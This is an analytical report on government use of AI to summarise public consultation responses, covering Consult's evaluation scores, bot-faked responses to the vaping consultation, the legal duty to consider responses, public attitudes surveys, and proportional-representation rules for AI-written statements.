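The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which measures how closely Consult's themes match a human reviewer's. Suppose a woman writes that she burns wood because gas is expensive and her electricity often fails. The reviewer gives her answer two themes, "cost" and "power cuts", but Consult finds only "cost". The score combines two fractions:

- *Precision* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer also chose, here 1 out of 1.
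- *Recall* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, here 1 out of 2.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. It ranges from 0, when no themes match, to 1, when they all match. The evaluators calculate F1 for each answer and average the scores.

The Scottish consultation received over 2,000 responses. Consult's average F1 score was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of answers. There is no agreed threshold for a good F1 score. People also disagree about themes, and in an earlier evaluation two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other.

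A high average score can still hide the complete loss of a rare view. Suppose there are 100 answers with one theme each, 97 about cost and three about power cuts. If Consult labels them all "cost", 97 answers score 1 and three score 0, for an average of 0.97. That is far higher than any average Consult has achieved in practice, but the minister would never hear about the power cuts.

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and that Consult's mistakes hardly changed the order. They illustrate this with the question that had the fewest themes:

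| Theme | Consult's count | Count after human review |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |
| J (the rarest of ten) | 6 | 10 |

They report that the top three themes "remain unchanged". The same three are at the top, but A and B have swapped places. An official relying on Consult alone would have told the minister that A was the most common theme, when the reviewers found that B was, by a wide margin. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

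Themes moved by an average of about one place or less across a whole list, so the order was roughly right but not accurate enough to support a claim about what people mentioned most.

Consult was also poor at identifying answers that fitted none of its themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of those 793 were human errors, and the reviewers later decided that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes. But in about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given" because they had found a reason in the answer.

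### The water review and the 83% figure

Consult's best-known job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales in 2025. The government later decided to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. In *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the government announced that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts had checked the results in 22 hours. Consult's F1 scores against two groups of human reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

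Twenty-two hours is not long enough to check every answer. Reviewers in two other evaluations took a median of 19 to 23 seconds per answer. At that speed, reviewers could check roughly 3,400 to 4,200 answers in 22 hours, which is less than a tenth of the total even if each response contained only one answer. Checking a sample is reasonable, but the officials who relied on the result had not read most of the answers during the check.

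The government also announced that Consult agreed with "one or both" of the human groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures come from different tests. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's collection of evaluations, reports that for 83% of responses, at least one reviewer gave exactly the same themes as Consult. Consult therefore had two chances to find a match, while each human group had one.

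The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Reviewers made no changes to Consult's themes for 64 to 69% of responses. If those are the figures for the two groups, both groups matched Consult on 64 + 69 − 83 = 50% of responses. We can then give each human group two chances as well, by asking how often it matched Consult, the other group, or both:

| | Matched one or both of the others |
|---|---|
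| Consult | 83% |
| First human group | 64 + 55 − 50 = 69% |
| Second human group | 69 + 55 − 50 = 74% |

Consult is still ahead, but by 9 to 14 points instead of 28.

Even this smaller lead may come from the way the test worked, because reviewers saw Consult's themes and changed the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each keep Consult's answer 80% of the time, independently of each other, and never make the same change. They agree with each other on only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of answers, so Consult appears to agree with each reviewer more than they agree with each other, simply because both started from its answers. A tired reviewer who accepts whatever is on the screen raises Consult's score further.

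In an earlier test in the DSIT record, which is more informative on this point, two policy advisers labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the themes he or she thought correct. The two advisers matched the senior adviser 70 to 73% of the time, and Consult did 62% of the time. The two advisers also matched each other only 62% of the time. They made procedural mistakes, such as skipping an answer, in about 2.5% of cases, while Consult made none. On this evidence, Consult was usable but slightly worse than the advisers, and it did in three minutes what took a person six hours.

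### Whose responses were they?

The water review received 50,114 responses, but 48,345 of them, or 96%, came through campaigns by four organisations (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The total can therefore make the public response look broader than it was. A joint survey by the petition group 38 Degrees and the charity Surfers Against Sewage supplied 28,458 responses. Only 1,769 people and organisations responded directly.

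People who answer through a campaign are real and have every right to do so, but the campaign chooses whom to contact and often how to word the questions. The Commission handled this fairly carefully. It combined campaign answers with the others only where the questions matched, noted where campaign answers had greatly increased the numbers, and separately described 970 identical template responses from WildFish, another campaign group.

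The Commission's policy experts individually analysed long submissions that did not follow the questionnaire, which came from water companies, regulators and other organisations. This makes sense for technical documents, but a water company could count on an expert reading its argument, while a customer's answer might reach the experts only as one more mention of a theme. This gives the customer less influence even if Consult makes no mistakes.

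### What theme counts leave out

Counting themes can reveal something the questionnaire missed. When the Commission asked which outcome mattered most, 361 people chose "other" and explained their choice. Nationalisation was the most common theme in their answers, raised by 19%, or about 69 people. The Commission might not have noticed this without the open question and a person or system to sort the replies.

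A count of themes does not include respondents' reasons. One person may want public ownership because bills are too high, and another because a company polluted the local river. A minister could respond to the first with a price cap and to the second with stricter enforcement, without nationalising anything. Two ministries with identical theme counts could therefore need different policies.

The evaluations also barely test for rare views. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions on reforming disability benefits. In its main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 answers and left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of them. The average F1 score was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers, although these reviewers also started from Consult's answers. When the team compared the order of the themes, it left out any theme that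 appeared in fewer than 5% of answers to a question. If 200 of 5,000 people had made the same complaint, Consult could have missed it every time without affecting that test.

The reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above", meaning they made a substantive point that no theme covered. The team saw this low figure as a sign that the list included all the common themes, which is probably right. But 4.5% of the 70,738 answers is about 3,200. This version of Consult could not choose "None of the above", so only a human reader could identify answers that did not fit. Reviewers also added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, which suggests that Consult more often misses points people made than assigns points they did not make.

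The team checked for one kind of unfairness, whether Consult handled disabled people's answers worse than other people's. On average, it did not. Its F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not, and reviewers used "None of the above" equally often for both groups. This is reassuring in a consultation about disability benefits, but these averages don't show whether Consult caught the concerns of people with a rare condition.

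The intensity of people's views is the hardest thing to preserve. A campaign website had asked people, "What impact would losing PIP have on your life", referring to Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. On the campaign's questions, Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second phase, with a single reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The evaluators called the results encouraging but did not explain the increase. In the main evaluation, policy experts revised the themes between phases, and similar revisions may have helped here.

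The low agreement in the first phase is understandable, because sensible readers may file the same person's account of what would happen to her without the benefit under different themes. Even if they all chose "loss of independence", that label would cover both someone who could no longer afford taxis and someone who could no longer get out of bed.

### Tools with other designs

The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). By the end of 2025 officials had used it on 200,000 responses to live consultations. *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (Horton, 2026) reports that the department has since rolled it out. CAT generates a list of themes from several LLM runs and searches separately for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". Officials read a random sample of the responses and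 correct the list before CAT maps themes to responses. A theme counts as present in an answer only if a majority of the models assign it.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes blind tests, in which people analysed consultation responses without seeing the AI's work. CAT's F1 score was 0.75 in the blind tests and 0.93 when people corrected its output. The two kinds of test used different questions, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough that scores from one kind should not be compared with scores from the other. Without human help, CAT found only about 75% of the themes that people had found.

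The department also reports over 92% "raw agreement" with human experts, which is a much easier standard to meet. Suppose there are 20 themes and an answer mentions one of them. If the AI picks the wrong one, it still agrees with the human about the 18 themes that neither chose, so raw agreement is 90% while F1 is zero. The department does give a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and it tells officials to present theme counts as estimates with a range of uncertainty. It recommends that they spend their time reviewing the themes and reading responses for the final report, and treats a formal check of the mapping as optional. Skipping the check would save money, but the Scottish reviewers discovered through such a check that A was not the most common theme.

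Other governments have let participants do more of the sorting. In 2015, Taiwan used a program called Polis to consult the public on regulating Uber. People wrote short statements and voted on each other's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Polis grouped people who voted alike and identified statements with support across the groups, but it wrote no text of its own. Officials discussed these statements at a public meeting with Uber and taxi drivers, and the results informed new rules.

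A more recent project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined this kind of voting with an LLM. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future. Moderators screened the ideas. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted them into topics and summarized the results for local leaders, who were preparing a 25-year plan.

If one resident complains about traffic, others can vote on the complaint, so officials learn how many participants agree with it, not just how many thought to mention it. Consult cannot measure this agreement. Anyone can also check the AI summary's claims against the vote totals. But a vote contains even less of a person's reasoning than a letter does, and the participants in both projects had chosen to take part, so the totals did not measure what the whole population wanted.

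### When most of the responses are fake

All these tools assume that a response comes from a person, but most responses to the 2023 consultation on vaping did not. The health department threw out 90,835 responses as fraudulent, or 76% of the total, which left 27,921. A study of the consultation by Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath appeared in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath, it was the first peer-reviewed study to document large-scale bot interference in an official public health consultation.

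Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives more detail from the study. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, but 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. The department excluded the fake responses, and the ban went ahead.

The fake responses consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. A tool such as Consult, which analyzes written answers, would have had none from these responses to analyze, so the themes would have looked normal even though the headline percentage was completely wrong. A simple script could have produced the responses, and the study does not establish that AI did, although *The Guardian* described them as the work of AI bots.

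Outsiders cannot verify which responses were fake, because the department has not disclosed its exact methods and refused to release some of the data that Maani and Gilmore requested. The department said that many of the fake responses were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses, in a pattern that did not fit the way people complete the form by hand. Maani and Gilmore thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign, but they could not identify who was responsible.

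The main result would hold even if the filter made some errors. If all 27,921 valid respondents answered the question, about 22,200 supported the restrictions and 5,700 opposed them. The majority would disappear only if about 16,500 of the responses the department excluded, or 18%, came from real opponents. That seems unlikely given how mechanical those responses were.

The next campaign may be harder to detect because an LLM can write thousands of different, plausible letters, which would affect the themes as well as the totals. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out that stricter checks against bots also make it harder for genuine respondents to take part. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report in which Maani and Gilmore also warned that consultations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk. A town council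 consulting on vape shops, for example, is unlikely to have a national department's ability to detect fraud. Text planted in submissions can also sway a consensus statement that an AI system bases on them.

### Does reading an AI summary satisfy the law?

Governments often have a legal duty to consider what people tell them, and the DSIT record admits to "legal and process-based concerns" about meeting it with AI. In the UK, the main test comes from a 1985 case in which a parent named Gunning challenged the London borough of Brent over its plans for local schools. Under what lawyers call the Gunning principles, a public body must:

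- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give people enough information to respond intelligently
- give them enough time to respond
- conscientiously take their responses into account when it makes the decision

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in 2014. The last one is the most relevant to AI. Courts have long accepted that a minister can rely on officials' summaries instead of reading every letter herself. But in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that a minister legally knows whatever her officials know, so somebody has to tell her about anything she needs to consider.

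This makes omissions more dangerous than clumsy wording. If the eight traffic objectors in the stove consultation were right, the ban might do little to improve the air in their streets. A minister whose summary left out their point could hardly claim to have considered it conscientiously, whether a civil servant or an LLM wrote the summary. Using AI would not in itself make her decision unlawful, and a good AI summary might put her in a stronger position than a poor human one.

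It is less clear whether a human must read each response. When civil servants analyse a consultation, somebody has at least looked at every letter, even if the minister has not, whereas with an AI tool some letters may go unread. One could argue that "conscientiously" describes a state of mind, which software cannot supply on the department's behalf. One could also argue that the duty concerns the points people make, and that a department can consider a point properly without reading all 4,000 letters that make it. The second argument seems more practical, but it works only if the tool reliably finds the points that few people make.

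Departments can avoid the question in small consultations. DSIT used Consult's underlying software on 800 responses about digital inclusion. The software helped staff find the main themes sooner, but the Incubator for AI found that they still had to read every response to write the full report. That use is hard to object to, though it saves much less time than people would expect from the announcement about the water review.

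In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite comments on most new rules and to consider the relevant material they receive. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about a hearing on livestock-market fees, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. The ruling therefore permits assistance, although the judges had human assistants in mind.

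American courts also expect an agency to respond to significant comments. A comment's significance depends on its content, not on how many people sent it. If one engineer shows that an agency has miscalculated the cost of a rule, the agency must respond to her point, but it need not answer 10,000 identical letters one by one. A ranking of themes by frequency would put the letters at the top and might omit the engineer's comment. An agency could instead tell an LLM to find every comment that, if correct, would require a change to the rule, then have its staff read those comments in full. An F1 score averaged over all the responses would be a very poor measure of how well the LLM had found them.

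## Surveys: whether people accept AI in this role

People who write to a ministry may not accept its use of AI even if the courts do. Answering a consultation is voluntary, so people's opinion of the tool can affect who responds as well as how legitimate the result seems.

### What people thought of Consult

The most detailed study of a tool already in use is Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* Nesta, a British research foundation, worked with the Incubator for AI, which built the tool, Consult. In May and June 2025, Nesta brought together 144 adults, broadly reflective of the UK population, in 18 small groups. Over about three and a half hours, they watched videos about AI, consultations and Consult, discussed the benefits and risks, and answered questions. At the end, 60% felt positive about the use of Consult in public services and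 18% felt negative.

Most participants were comfortable because Consult does a limited task, people oversee it, and it makes no decisions. One liked that AI was "doing the donkey work". Participants were also more often dissatisfied with existing consultations (43%) than satisfied (27%).

They were less sure about the risks. The level of risk was acceptable to 42% and unacceptable to 34%, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of 144. They wanted to know what departments would do with the time and money saved, what the tool would cost to maintain, and whether the model leaned left or right. More than three-quarters worried that someone could manipulate the model with misleading text, even after hearing the developers' plans to prevent it. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight, and they wanted officials to check more responses for more important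 decisions.

Participants may have thought too highly of the tool. One benefit they discussed was that Consult captures and categorises every response, while people may miss a few. Consult processes every response, but it may still miss points within them. In the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, human reviewers marked far more answers as "Other" than Consult did. Participants might have accepted Consult even knowing this, but Nesta didn't ask them about that comparison.

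Several groups also wanted departments to say when they use AI, but some feared that disclosure would discourage people from responding.

### Who might stay away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested whether telling people that AI performs a task in a deliberation affects their willingness to take part. They surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from a list of 12, such as selecting participants or summarizing what they said. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to humans, keeping the descriptions almost identical. When humans did the task, 47.4% of answers expressed willingness to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share expecting a good-quality discussion was 56.9% for human tasks and 47.5% for AI tasks.

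People were especially wary of AI summarizing, organizing arguments and aggregating opinions, which are the tasks governments most want it to do. They rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking.

Willingness fell by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and by about 0.13 more for each additional point in how risky people thought AI was for society. Other things being equal, someone two points more worried than average would lose 0.56 points, while someone two points less worried would lose only 0.04. The loss was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more, or thought it could have humanlike qualities. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this split over AI a new "deliberative divide" because it doesn't follow differences in education and income, as the usual divides do. Organisers who balance an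 assembly by age, region and education could therefore miss it.

These answers were hypothetical, but most people who receive a real invitation also have to decide before they have seen the AI at work. The favourable ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments came from people who had already agreed to take part. The same limitation applies to the experiment in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues), which involved about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026. Such studies can measure trust after people use a tool, but they can't show who would have stayed away.

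If people behaved as they said they would, about 16% of those willing to join a human-run process would drop out of an AI-run one (7.4/47.4). Suppose 1,000 people would normally answer a consultation on using AI to assess benefit claims, and 400 of them oppose it. If 160 opponents stay away, opposition among respondents falls from 40% to 29% (240 of 840), and even a perfect summary of the responses would understate it. This is the worst case. If supporters and opponents dropped out at the same rate, opposition would stay at 40%. The bias would probably be small in the stove consultation, because there is little reason to expect views on AI to correlate with views on stoves.

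The risk is greatest when the consultation is about AI itself, as in Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. People who distrust technology may not respond, and Canada's official summaries poorly represented those who did.

Hiding the use of AI might keep more people involved, but it would mislead them. Making the AI optional would be better. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a German assembly whose members could choose whether and when to ask a chatbot about the experts' material. A ministry could similarly promise that a person would read the response of anyone who asked. This would take little staff time if few people asked, and if many did, the ministry would learn something about how much they trusted the tool.

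### Help is more welcome than a substitute

Surveys in several countries find more support for AI that helps people or their representatives than for AI that takes their place. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. In both countries, more people supported AI that helped members of parliament make better decisions than AI that made decisions for them. Resistance to handing over decisions was especially strong in the UK. Women and older people were more sceptical in both countries, and people who trusted the government were more accepting. Right-leaning respondents were more supportive in the UK, but in Japan the link with ideology was weak or reversed. Findings about who distrusts AI may therefore not carry over from one country to another.

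The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Nearly half (49.7%) chose AI that would help them understand the issues while they decided. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to. Much of the objection to AI making decisions therefore seems to be about losing a say, whether to an AI or to another person.

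People were also more willing to use AI to find common ground whenever that might be useful (38.0%) than to base new policy or rules on the result (13.5%). Similarly, 26.6% would let AI represent their arguments, but only 9.5% would send it to a meeting in their place. The sample was young, urban and online, with 67% under 35, so it doesn't represent the world's population. The low figures are more striking because one might expect such a group to be unusually open to AI.

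Americans seem doubtful about using AI to reach Congress. In *Constituent Engagement Survey Results*, Moses, Neblo and Minozzi (2025) surveyed 1,001 adults and asked roughly half of them about a chatbot on a member's website. Thirty-one percent said they would be likely to use one, and 21% thought it would be an effective way for members to hear from people like them. The figures for in-person town halls with an independent moderator were 61% and 68%. But only about 22% of the full sample said they had contacted a member of Congress in the past year, and surveys tend to overstate such contact. Moses and colleagues warn that stated willingness doesn't reliably predict what people will do.

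Elections provide a rough check on survey answers. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a 2024 study found that more than 60% of its sample would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in decisions and politicians 75%. But an "AI mayor" that stood for election in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, lost support in later elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. The two results are compatible, since voting for an AI candidate is a bigger step than giving AI a quarter of the say. The Tama result does show that attention to an AI politician doesn't always lead to lasting support.

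### Accepted but wrong, accurate but unwelcome

People may accept a tool because they misunderstand it. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes a participant who found an AI interviewer suitable for standardized interviews because they thought it would stick to a script. The system actually generated most of what it said during the conversation.

The way a survey describes AI also affects people's answers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about the benefits of AI in routine government work trusted government more than those who read about purely human management. Descriptions that emphasized the tensions in relying on AI reduced trust and made people feel they were losing control. A ministry could therefore get a better survey result by changing the description without improving the tool.

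The experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* shows how people can trust an unfaithful picture of public opinion. Participants voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, and some then explored a display of other people's experiences and their predicted votes. The researchers wanted everyone to face a defeat, so they showed each person profiles that mostly disagreed with them. Supporters and opponents of the higher wage therefore saw opposite majorities, which couldn't both accurately represent the same participants.

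Even so, the display increased trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not given an AI interview. They also reported understanding the decision better, although the researchers had fixed the result. One participant correctly suspected that the vote percentages "were not real", but was reassured by hearing their own voice among the profiles, which used genuine recordings. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). The researchers suggest that these participants may have felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing.

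Accuracy doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 Americans try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents, had an AI delegate interview them and join such a discussion on their behalf, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Everyone tried all three, in random order:

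| Process | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Speaking for oneself | 7.6 |
| AI delegate | 6.9 |
| Single AI | 6.1 |

Participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately and had said only things they would have said themselves. But they preferred to speak for themselves, and differences in the accuracy ratings explained almost none of that preference. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". The rejection was mild, with a score of 6.9, and participants rated the delegates' process about as fair as speaking for themselves. On this evidence, though, people would be less satisfied with delegates than with speaking for themselves even if the delegates were more accurate.

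Anthis and colleagues report that the delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself, based on one questionnaire. The delegates closed about 58% (0.33/0.57) on the direct comparison of the three processes and 40% (0.08/0.20) on ratings collected during the processes. The other speakers were also artificial, so the study did not test delegates against a real discussion among people. When asked to imagine such a discussion, participants split evenly between that and using a delegate.

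People may also accept AI in this role because they expect little from government. In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. People who think nobody reads their letters may see an AI summary as an improvement, even if it leaves out much of what they wrote.

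*Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) draws on the author's nearly two decades of work with local governments, which in his experience collect people's views and then do little with them. He describes a case that went better in Evanston, Illinois. In 2022 the city received data showing that life expectancy in one mostly Black neighborhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before releasing the data, officials invited residents to examine it and add what they knew, and residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem. Residents had seen the evidence and could challenge it, which gave their trust a better basis than a favourable description of a tool would.

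### Whether officials check the summaries

An AI summary would gain authority in practice only if officials relied on it without reading the letters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that people working in the US Congress use AI to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments, with little oversight. British members of parliament disagree about using it, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Some say it saves time, and others fear that it will damage public trust. One member, Mark Sewards, launched an AI version of himself to answer constituents, then had to add safeguards after journalists got strange answers from it.

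None of this shows whether officials check what AI tells them about public opinion, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that question. A good experiment would give officials AI summaries with known omissions and record how many looked at the original letters, but nobody appears to have run one. The nearest evidence comes from the evaluations of Consult, in which reviewers left its themes unchanged for most answers. This could mean that they agreed with the themes or that they deferred to the tool. The reviewers were checking answers as part of an evaluation, so officials drafting a bill would probably check less.

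Studies of other people give some reason for concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Similarly, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found, among 2,004 people, that AI summaries stressing the benefits of something were more persuasive to readers who trusted AI more.

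Officials might spot errors better, since they know the subject and may have to defend their decisions. According to the safety report, overreliance on automated systems seems to vary with accountability. But if the same pattern holds in government, the officials most enthusiastic about AI would be the least likely to catch its mistakes, and they may well be the ones who volunteer to run it.

Omissions would be the hardest errors to catch. Reviewers of Consult could see each answer when they checked its themes, but an official who wants to know what a summary left out must go back to the letters. If extra effort discourages officials as it did the people labelling data, they will correct omissions less often than wrong labels.

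## Formal tests of proportional representation

Omissions are easier to catch when the summary is a short list of statements that participants have voted on. A computer can then check whether the list fails to represent any large group of people who agree with each other.

The standard check is justified representation, which Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* as a requirement for committee elections. Suppose *n* people each approve some statements from a list, and an organiser selects *k* statements, or one for every *n*/*k* people. Any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement must then include someone who approves a selected one.

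In symbols, let *Aᵢ* be the set of statements that person *i* approves, and *W* the selected list. The list fails if there is a group *S* for which all three of these hold:

- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k* (the group is large enough)
- ⋂ *Aᵢ* ≠ ∅ over all *i* in *S* (its members all approve at least one statement in common)
- *Aᵢ* ∩ *W* = ∅ for every *i* in *S* (none of them approves anything on the list)

### An example with 100 people

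A town council asks 100 residents about its high street and wants to print five of their comments in a report. The threshold is 100/5 = 20 people.

| Residents | Comments they approve |
|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, C, D and E, which all ask for fewer cars |
| 25 | Only F, which asks for more disabled parking |
| 15 | Only G, which asks for a public toilet |

If the council prints the five most approved comments, it prints A to E. This list fails the test because the 25 residents who want disabled parking agree with each other, but none of the five comments represents them. Replacing E with F fixes this and still leaves the group of 60 with four comments.

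The 15 people who want a toilet have no claim, because a group needs at least 20. The threshold would fall to 16.7 with six comments and 14.3 with seven, so they would have a claim with seven comments but not with six. The length of the list therefore determines which groups are large enough to have a claim, and the council may have chosen five comments only because five fit on a page. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with a slightly lower threshold, roughly *n*/(*k* + 1), which would give the 15 a claim with six comments.

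The rule also applies to every smaller group within a group, so one satisfied member is not enough to settle the whole group's claim. If one of the 25 approved A as well as F, the other 24 would still be enough to have a claim. The council could leave out F only if at least six of the 25 approved something else on the list.

A list that passes always exists, and the council can find one by picking the comment with the most supporters, setting those people aside, and repeating this with whoever is left. Suppose that after five picks, 20 people who agreed on a comment still had nothing they agreed with on the list. In every round their comment was available and had at least 20 supporters left, so each pick must have satisfied at least 20 new people. Five picks would then have satisfied all 100, which contradicts the assumption. In this example the method picks A, then F, then G, so the toilet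 is included although the rule didn't require it.

With a single consensus statement, *k* is 1 and the threshold is all 100 people. The rule then protects no minority, so it is not useful for assessing a text from the Habermas Machine. The veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose is one alternative. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) offers two more. One searches for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. The other draws a statement by lottery, with the odds set so that no group could use its proportional share of influence to make all its members better off.

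### Sharing out the list

A list can pass the test and still be badly proportioned. If the council printed A, F and three comments that nobody approved, the list would pass because the 60 and the 25 would each have one comment they approved.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter rule called balanced justified representation. It must be possible to assign each of the *n* people to one of the *k* statements in a way that meets two conditions. Each statement must represent *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. In addition, no group of at least *n*/*k* people may all rate the same other statement at or above a given level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

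In the high-street example, each comment can represent at most 20 residents. The group of 60 needs at least three comments, because two would leave 20 of them unrepresented, and 20 people are entitled to a comment. The group of 25 needs comment F. That leaves a fifth place, which the council could give to the toilet comment.

An older remedy, extended justified representation, gives very large groups a claim to several statements. Fish and colleagues object that this can reward vagueness when people rate statements on a scale. Suppose a list of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that she rates 3 and the other rates 0, and there are also two bland statements that both rate 2. The extended rule adds up each person's ratings, so the bland pair (2 + 2 = 4) scores higher than the specific pair (3 + 0 = 3). The balanced rule counts only the one statement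 that represents each person, so it requires the specific pair, which suits a minister who wants to know what people think.

### When an LLM writes the statements

These rules can overlook a group with a shared view if the list can contain only comments that people wrote. Suppose the 25 residents had written two differently worded comments about disabled parking, and 13 approved only one while 12 approved only the other. Neither group would reach 20, so neither would have a claim. An LLM could write a comment that all 25 would approve.

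Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice. The LLM has two jobs. It writes statements for a group, and it predicts how each person would rate any statement, based on what that person has said. With 100 people and five statements, the process is as follows:

1. The LLM writes the statement that does best by its 20 keenest supporters, meaning that the least keen of those 20 rates it as highly as possible.
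2. The process uses the predicted ratings to assign those 20 people to the statement, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies the balanced rule for every possible statement, including those nobody wrote. If any 20 people would all rate some statement "excellent" or better, they are all still present at the start of the first round in which the process sets one of them aside. The LLM could therefore have written that statement in that round. It chose a statement whose 20 strongest supporters all rate it at least as highly. The person set aside is one of those supporters, so she rates her statement "excellent" or better, which satisfies the rule for the group.

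The proof assumes that the LLM always finds the best statement and predicts every rating exactly, which no real LLM does. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove a weaker guarantee for imperfect models in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*. If predictions are off by at most β and the LLM's statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the guarantee loosens by 2β + δ. If predictions are off by up to one point and the LLM always finds the best statement, the guarantee loosens by two points, which is a lot on a seven-level scale. Some errors in generating statements also increase how large a group must be to have a claim to representation.

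Fish and colleagues also prove that no process can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if the LLM can read the opinions of only 16 of the 100 people at a time. Their proof uses contrived opinions, however. If opinions follow some pattern, as they usually do, the LLM can work from a random sample whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population, so the method could in principle serve a whole country.

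### A trial on abortion

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues tried the process on American opinion about abortion. They recruited 100 US residents who matched the country by gender and 2020 vote. Participants answered open questions, summed up their position, and rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).

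To test GPT-4o's predictions, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had the model guess it from the person's other answers. The guesses were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. This accuracy is good but well short of the exact knowledge the proof assumes.

The process then produced five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. A new group of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their matched statement captured their views "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

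GPT-4o did nearly as well without the algorithm. When the researchers gave it everyone's answers and asked for five representative statements, 78 people rated their matched statement in the top two levels. Much of the success therefore seems to come from having five statements instead of one, on a subject where the main positions are familiar.

Fish and colleagues also looked for groups who would all have been better off with a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people for the algorithm's list and nine for the simple one. Both are far below the 20 needed for a claim, so neither list failed. But this test compared each list with only five alternatives, while the theorem covers every possible statement. The group of five preferred a statement that called for criminalizing abortion in all cases, which shows that a list can pass the test and still omit a strongly held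 position.

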